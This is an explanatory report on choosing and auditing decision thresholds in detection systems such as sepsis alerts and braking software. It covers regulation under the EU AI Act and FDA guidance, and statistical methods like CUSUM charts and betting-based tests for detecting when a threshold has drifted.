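A group that recommends a threshold may weigh errors by how they affect its own members. The tuberculosis estimate suggests this, since it included physicians' fees and reputations. A recommended number can also stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply. Scientists commonly accept a 5% risk of a false positive, and Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's statement that such levels had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

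The same false-alarm rate also implies different values at hospitals with different base rates. For a detector with a d′ of 2, a 5% false-alarm rate is the best choice only if a miss is about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm when 1 case in 10 is real, or about 27 times as bad when 1 case in 100 is real. A professional society that wants hospitals to apply the same values would do better to recommend a relative weight for the two errors and let each hospital combine it with its own base rate.

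### The regulator

Regulators can protect people who have no say in a company's decision, and they can enforce what they decide. But they can concentrate on the error that is easier to test, as the American braking standard does with misses.

Approving a technology is also a threshold decision. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) applies signal detection theory to AI regulation, where a regulator can wrongly block a harmless technology or wrongly allow a harmful one. The decision depends on the expected loss from wrongly blocking divided by the expected loss from wrongly allowing. The regulator should intervene at once if this ratio is low enough, let the technology spread if it is high enough, and otherwise wait and monitor, as in Wald's test. Both cutoffs depend partly on d′, which here measures how well current science can tell harmful technologies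 from harmless ones.

If the public doesn't trust the science, d′ is effectively zero for them. Each interest group then judges the technology by its own view of the costs, and Kaivanto expects the groups to polarise.

Kaivanto thinks that regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials limited in time and scale, suit the middle range because they limit the possible harm while everyone learns more about how bad errors would be. But he thinks they don't suit general-purpose AI models, because nobody can credibly estimate how bad errors would be for a system with so many uses. Jeffrey made nearly the same objection to accepting a scientific law. The consequences of errors are much easier to identify once a company has put the model to a particular use, such as pausing a call recorder.

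The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates many such uses as "high-risk", including software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and how the company measured it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.

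The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Article 9 comes closest. It requires companies to test a system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The company therefore has to decide what is good enough, but the Act doesn't require it to state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Article 15 doesn't require the accuracy figure to separate the two errors either, even though a system that never acts can be more than 99% accurate when the event is rare.

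A stop button is useful only to someone with the time and information to use it. The Patriot illustrates this limit of the oversight duty, although the Act doesn't cover military systems. When a system has to act within a second, people can meaningfully control it only by choosing the threshold beforehand, which makes the missing statement about errors more important.

Under the original text, these duties would start in August 2026 for uses such as emergency calls, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

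### The people who bear the errors

If the choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, the people who suffer the errors have a strong claim to make that choice. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a diagnostic threshold reflects the losses to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the health system.

The case for letting the affected person choose the threshold is strongest when both kinds of error harm that person. An unnecessary shock and an untreated arrhythmia both harm the patient with the defibrillator, who may reasonably fear one more than the other. A doctor can explain how often each is likely to happen and program the device to match the patient's preference.

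It is harder to apply when the errors fall on different people. Braking too late may injure a pedestrian, while braking needlessly may injure the driver behind. Each would prefer a threshold that shifts the risk to the other, but neither knows in advance which position they will be in. Elaine Herzberg had no part in Uber's decision, and probably no one could have identified her beforehand to ask her.

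A public body can still ask a cross-section of people before they know which error might affect them. The inspection experiments suggest asking about outcomes instead of threshold settings, because people are poor at translating one into the other. The body could ask how many false alarms people would accept to catch one more real event, and engineers could work out the threshold from the answers.

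## How to detect that a threshold has drifted

Even a carefully chosen threshold can later produce different errors. The first visible sign is usually a change in the *alert rate*, the share of all cases on which the system acts, because people can count alerts without knowing which were right. During the pandemic, sepsis alerts surged at hospitals that hadn't changed the threshold. The surge showed that something had changed but didn't identify the cause.

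### Four causes that look alike

The alert rate combines three quantities:

alert rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

Somebody may have edited the threshold setting. All the scores may have shifted, for example because a new sensor reads high. The event may have become more common. Or the evidence may now separate events from non-events less well, which means d′ has fallen.

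The earlier detector, with a d′ of 2 and a threshold 2.15 standard deviations above the no-event average, acts on 44% of events and 1.6% of non-events. This example assumes a different event rate, 1 case in 100, which gives an alert rate of 2%. Each change in the table doubles the alert rate.

| What changed | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alert rate | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
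| Nothing | 1% | 44% | 1.6% | 2% | 22% |
| Someone lowered the threshold to 1.82 | 1% | 57% | 3.5% | 4% | 14% |
| Every score rose by 0.33 | 1% | 57% | 3.5% | 4% | 14% |
| Events became more common | 5.7% | 44% | 1.6% | 4% | 63% |
| Noise grew by 19%, so d′ fell to 1.7 | 1% | 45% | 3.6% | 4% | 11% |

Raising the threshold to bring the alert rate back to 2% would be right if the scores had shifted, but a mistake if events had become more common. At a base rate of 5.7%, someone who still considered a miss about ten times as bad as a false alarm should lower the threshold to about 1.25, and the alert rate would rise to 14%.

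A steady alert rate is also weak evidence that the system still detects events as well as it did. If the signal from real events became half as strong, d′ would fall to 1 and the hit rate would drop from 44% to 13%. The alert rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.7%, because most alerts were already false alarms.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Version log | Fixed bank of test cases | Labelled sample of recent cases |
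|---|---|---|---|
| Edited setting | Shows the edit | Different results | Hit and false-alarm rates both rise |
| Shifted scores, from the inputs | No edit | Same results | Hit and false-alarm rates both rise |
| Higher base rate | No edit | Same results | More events, same two rates |
| Noisier evidence | No edit | Same results | More false alarms, hardly any more hits |

A version log helps only if it covers everything that affects the score, including the software that prepares the inputs. A company that rents a language model may not learn of every change its supplier makes, but it can detect many of them by running the same stored cases each week and comparing the answers. Stored cases bypass the sensors, so this test won't reveal a problem such as a dirty camera lens. Engineers have to test sensors separately, for instance by pointing the camera at a known target.

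Checking only the alerts identifies some causes of drift quickly. Of 50 alerts, about 11 would normally be true, compared with about 31 if events had become more common. Distinguishing lower scores for the threshold from noisier evidence takes about a thousand checked alerts, because the shares of true alerts are close, at 14% and 11%. An auditor does better with labels for a sample of all cases, which also give the hit rate.

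For a system that accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary, response times can replace some of those labels. If the error rate in the drift-diffusion example rose from 12% to 20%, a lowered boundary would reduce the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.42 seconds, while weaker evidence would increase it to 0.87 seconds.

### Page's chart

Before looking for a cause, the auditor has to decide whether the change is more than chance. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a method for factory inspection called the CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum". It is the version of Wald's test that restarts at zero, so that a long normal period can't hide a later change. If the total reaches an upper limit, the chart gives an alarm. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, give a general form of the rule, which in its basic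 version is

new total = max(0, old total + evidence from the latest case).

The evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test. To check whether the alert rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, the auditor adds ln(4/2) = 0.693 for every alert and ln(96/98) = −0.021 for every case without one. While the rate stays at 2%, these steps average −0.0063 per case and the total stays near zero. At 4% they average +0.0079. With a limit of 5, the standard approximations are

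cases needed to detect the change ≈ (5 − 1 + e⁻⁵) / 0.0079 ≈ 500

cases between false alarms ≈ (e⁵ − 5 − 1) / 0.0063 ≈ 22,000.

Allowing for overshoot at the limit raises these figures to about 540 and 28,000. When the chart signals, the system has typically sent about 20 alerts since the change instead of the usual 10. A hospital that scores 200 new patients a day would detect the change in two and a half days and investigate a false alarm about every 16 weeks.

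| Limit | Cases to detect a doubling | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 260 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 500 | 22,000 |
| 7 | 760 | 170,000 |

The audit needs its own threshold for raising an alarm, and whoever sets it must weigh needless investigations against the harm done while a real change goes unnoticed. Each alarm casts suspicion on the vendor's product, so the vendor has a reason to prefer a high threshold and shouldn't choose it alone.

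Someone must also choose the size of change to look for. The same chart takes about 1,400 cases to detect a rise to 3%, and it can't detect a fall. Detecting a fall requires a second chart, which takes about 1,300 cases to detect a drop from 2% to 1% because a shortage of alerts becomes clear slowly.

*Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) cites the main theoretical support for Page's method, results by Gary Lorden (1971) and George Moustakides (1986) showing that no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms. Like Wald's guarantee, this assumes independent cases and a known normal rate. If the normal alert rate were really 2.3%, the chart in the example would give false alarms three times as often. An ordinary winter could easily change a hospital's alert rate by that much, so the auditor needs a normal rate for each season.

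After an alarm, Gandy and Lau let the chart keep running instead of resetting it to zero, because a reset discards the evidence that the problem continues. They cap the total so that it can fall reasonably soon once conditions return to normal. This approach would suit a temporary surge in illness better than a permanent fault.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart is certain to give a false alarm eventually, as is an ordinary test that someone keeps repeating. Farran calls this a "fundamental trap" for people who monitor models (*When Your Model Stops Working*, 2026). A newer family of tests limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, no matter how often anyone checks.

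The easiest way to understand them is as bets. Imagine an auditor who starts with $1 and bets that the alert rate has doubled. Every alert doubles the money, and every case without one reduces it by about 2%. If the rate is still 2%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1.

Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If nothing has changed, an auditor who raises an alarm on reaching $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, and can check after every case without increasing that risk. Statisticians call the running amount of money an *e-process*. With these bets it equals Wald's likelihood ratio, but the guarantee holds for any bets that are fair or unfavourable when nothing has changed, so the auditor doesn't need to describe the change exactly.

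At an alert rate of 4%, the auditor reaches $20 after about 380 cases if the change is there from the start. A later change takes much longer to detect. After 10,000 normal cases, almost nothing remains of the initial $1, and winning it back takes about 8,000 cases at the new rate.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a solution in which the auditor stakes a fresh $1 at every case, so some bet always begins close to the change. The auditor adds up the money from all the bets. While nothing has changed, the average total can't exceed the amount staked, which is $1 per case. If the auditor waits for a total of $22,000 before giving an alarm, false alarms must be at least 22,000 cases apart on average. A CUSUM chart has the same kind of limit. This method notices late changes quickly, but the auditor gives up the 5% limit on the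 chance of ever giving a false alarm.

Farran's own method, PITMonitor, keeps the lifetime limit. It checks whether a model's probabilities are still calibrated and estimates when any change began. On a standard set of artificial data, it detected changes about as reliably as the best alternatives in all three scenarios, but it took much longer when the change affected only part of the data, which is how many real faults begin.

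### Monitoring with few labels

Calibration and error rates both need true answers, and somebody usually has to pay an expert for them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of true labels by having another model label many more cases. They then correct for that model's mistakes:

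estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, by the model's labels + (true error − error by the model's labels) on labelled cases

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the labelling model is poor, though a poor model saves little time. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than a stated tolerance. In the tests, it received 1 true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step.

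| Test | Error passed the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasingly noisy pictures | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model, harder questions from step 200 | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the image test. Adding labels generated by a model shortened the delay before the alarm by about a fifth for images and an eighth for the language model. A better labelling model shortened it more. The alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with the weakest of the five models tested.

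Those delays would be longer in most real audits, which would allow less than the 25% chance of a false alarm that Zhang and colleagues used by default. Their monitor also averages over the whole period since release, because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration. If a system works well for 10,000 cases and its error rate then rises by twice the tolerance, the average won't pass the limit for another 10,000 cases. A system with a long good record needs a monitor that gives more weight to recent cases.

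### Labels that arrive late or never

Some labels take weeks to arrive. If a hospital scores 200 patients a day and needs 30 days to establish who had sepsis, it will score 6,000 patients after a change before the first day's labels are complete. Collecting the 500 cases that the chart needs adds little to this delay. Using only the labels that arrive early makes the system seem better than it is, because doctors confirm obvious cases first. The auditor should compare groups of patients who have all had the same time to receive a diagnosis, and watch the scores and alert rate while waiting for the labels.

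Other labels never arrive because the system didn't act. A hospital investigates the patients it has alerts for, and a bank investigates the payments it blocks, so neither learns much about misses. An auditor can estimate the number of misses by checking a random sample of cases below the threshold. In 100,000 cases, the example detector raises 2,000 alerts and misses 560 events among the other 98,000. Checking 2,000 of those at random would find about 11 misses, and the auditor could conclude that the true total was probably between 270 and 970. This range is wide, but the auditor could not estimate the total from alerts alone.

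The auditor can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. In the example, cases within one standard deviation below the threshold make up 11% of those without an alert but contain 65% of the misses. If the auditor checks one in ten of these cases and one in a hundred of the rest, each miss found in the first group counts as 10 in the estimated total, and each miss in the second counts as 100. The auditor still needs to check some low scores, because a failed sensor can give a real emergency a very low score. For example, if a defibrillator failed to sense fibrillation, a sample taken only from just below the threshold would not include that case.

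Acting on an alert can also remove the evidence that the alert was correct. Of every 100 alerts in the example, 22 are true. If prompt treatment prevents half of those events, the records will contain only 11, so the alarm will look less accurate the better the treatment works. Staff might then raise the threshold and withhold treatment that was working. A model retrained on the same records could learn to treat the danger signs as harmless.

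To avoid this, the auditor can judge an alert by evidence the action can't change, such as a blood sample taken before treatment or camera footage from before the car braked. Where no such evidence exists, the auditor needs a randomised comparison like the defibrillator trials, which were acceptable because doctors didn't know which setting was safer. A trial would be unacceptable if it switched off a warning that everyone had good reason to think was saving lives.

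None of these methods can detect a rise in rare catastrophic misses soon enough. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 5 needs about 20 events to detect that their rate has doubled, which is too many if each event is a death. Engineers can instead regularly feed artificial emergencies into the system and record the margin by which it detects them, since that margin may shrink long before a miss occurs. They should also investigate every catastrophic miss individually, as doctors did with the ten defibrillators that didn't fire in time.

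### Running a second version silently

A company that wants to change a threshold can first run the new setting alongside the live one without letting it act. Both settings receive the same cases, so a change in the base rate affects both equally. To find out which is better, the company only needs to check the cases where they disagree, which saves a lot of work.

If the live threshold in the example is 2.15 and the silent one is 1.82, they disagree on about 2,000 of every 100,000 cases. Checking these cases would show that the lower threshold catches 133 more events and raises 1,860 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra event. Whoever is responsible for the value judgment can then decide whether catching the extra events justifies the extra false alarms.

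Keeping the old version running silently after an update also helps diagnose drift. If both versions' alert rates rise, the cases or the sensors have probably changed. If only the new version's rate rises, the update is the most likely cause.

Silent running can't show how people would respond to the extra alerts. It is also vulnerable to the problem of prevented outcomes, because the live system's actions still affect what happens to the patients the silent system scores. Engineers must run the silent system on the same hardware and under the same load as the live one to know whether its decisions would have come in time.

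### Reviewers' standards shift too

The people who label data have thresholds of their own, and these can drift too. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed volunteers a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Their judgments shifted in the same way when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. In the dot experiments, neither warning volunteers about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented the shift.

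This is the opposite of the best-threshold rule, which requires stronger evidence when an event becomes rarer. It could also badly mislead an audit. If sepsis became less common and reviewers started counting milder cases, the measured base rate would stay nearly constant while the hit rate seemed to fall, and the auditor would blame the machine for a change in the reviewers' criteria.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a different kind of shift, in the criteria people use to grade language models' answers. Nine practitioners tried a tool that helped them write grading criteria and check automatic graders against their own judgments. They revised the criteria as they read the answers, because they had to grade answers to work out the criteria they needed for grading. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. The study shows that it happens, but nine participants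 are too few to show how often.

Some of that drift is an improvement, since a reviewer who has seen more failures may well have a better idea of what counts as one. An auditor who accepts the new standard has to apply it to the old cases too, or the two periods aren't comparable. To detect unintended shifts, the auditor can mix previously labelled cases into the reviewers' work without identifying them. Keeping the share of events in each batch constant should also help, because rarity changed the volunteers' judgments in the dot experiments.

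### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. This *post-market monitoring* means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The company must base its monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to establish a template for the plan by February 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this requirement with one for guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

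The July regulation also adopted the Commission's proposal to postpone the duties on accuracy, risk management and human oversight, and fixed their starting dates at December 2027 and August 2028. It didn't postpone the article on monitoring. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, concludes that the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents have applied to high-risk AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. That is a plausible reading, but the EU also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system to monitor.

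Systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin will mostly remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to threshold drift, because a change in patients or sensors can double a system's errors while its design stays the same.

US guidance for medical devices is more specific about thresholds but isn't binding. In a January 2025 draft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers report a device's performance at different thresholds, or "operating points", and for important groups of patients at each one. If a hospital can change the threshold, the instructions should explain when each choice is appropriate and how users can see which one is in use.

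The draft also says that manufacturers should generally have a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. In October 2026, the FDA listed finishing this guidance among its priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). That August, a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI.

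The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, under US law, a manufacturer with an authorised change-control plan can make certain changes planned in advance without a new submission. The plan sets performance requirements for those changes. It could presumably cover some threshold edits, in which case the manufacturer's own log may be the main evidence of when they happened. The plan does not address drift that occurs without an edit.

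Independent monitoring is only beginning. On 3 December 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI's chief, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that the nonprofit was looking for hospitals to help develop a method. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he urged buyers to decide how they would detect failures and who could take a device offline.

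### A threshold record

To tell whether a threshold has drifted, an auditor needs to know what it originally did and what its owners meant it to do. The table lists what a record of this should contain, with entries filled in for the example detector as if a hospital used it.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and action | Definition of sepsis, including when it begins; the alert and the response expected from staff |
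| Setting | 2.15, with the software version, date and name of the person who approved it |
| Value judgment | One miss is as bad as 10 false alarms; who decided this and whom they consulted |
| Base rate | 1%, with the source, date and normal seasonal range |
| Expected errors | Hit rate 44%, false-alarm rate 1.6%, with the number of cases tested and results for important groups |
| Alternatives | Hit rate 57% and false-alarm rate 3.5% at a threshold of 1.82 |
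| Delay | Deadline, typical and slowest times to take effect, and how the error rates count late alerts |
| Test bank | Stored cases and the system's results on the day of release |
| Checks for misses | 2,000 random cases below the threshold per 100,000, with some old cases to test the reviewers |
| Alarm for drift | CUSUM limit of 5: about 500 cases to detect a doubled alert rate, 22,000 between false alarms |
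| Response | Who investigates, how soon, and who can change the threshold or switch the system off |
| Change log | Every edit to the setting, model, inputs, sensors, event definition and reviewers' instructions |

The hospital should complete most of these entries before the system goes live, because someone who writes down the value judgment afterwards can always find a ratio that justifies the existing threshold. Later entries should add to the record without overwriting it, so that an investigator can see which setting was in force for any decision. For each decision, the system should also store the score, the threshold, when the evidence arrived and when the action took effect. It should do the same for cases in which it didn't act, or at least for a random sample of them.
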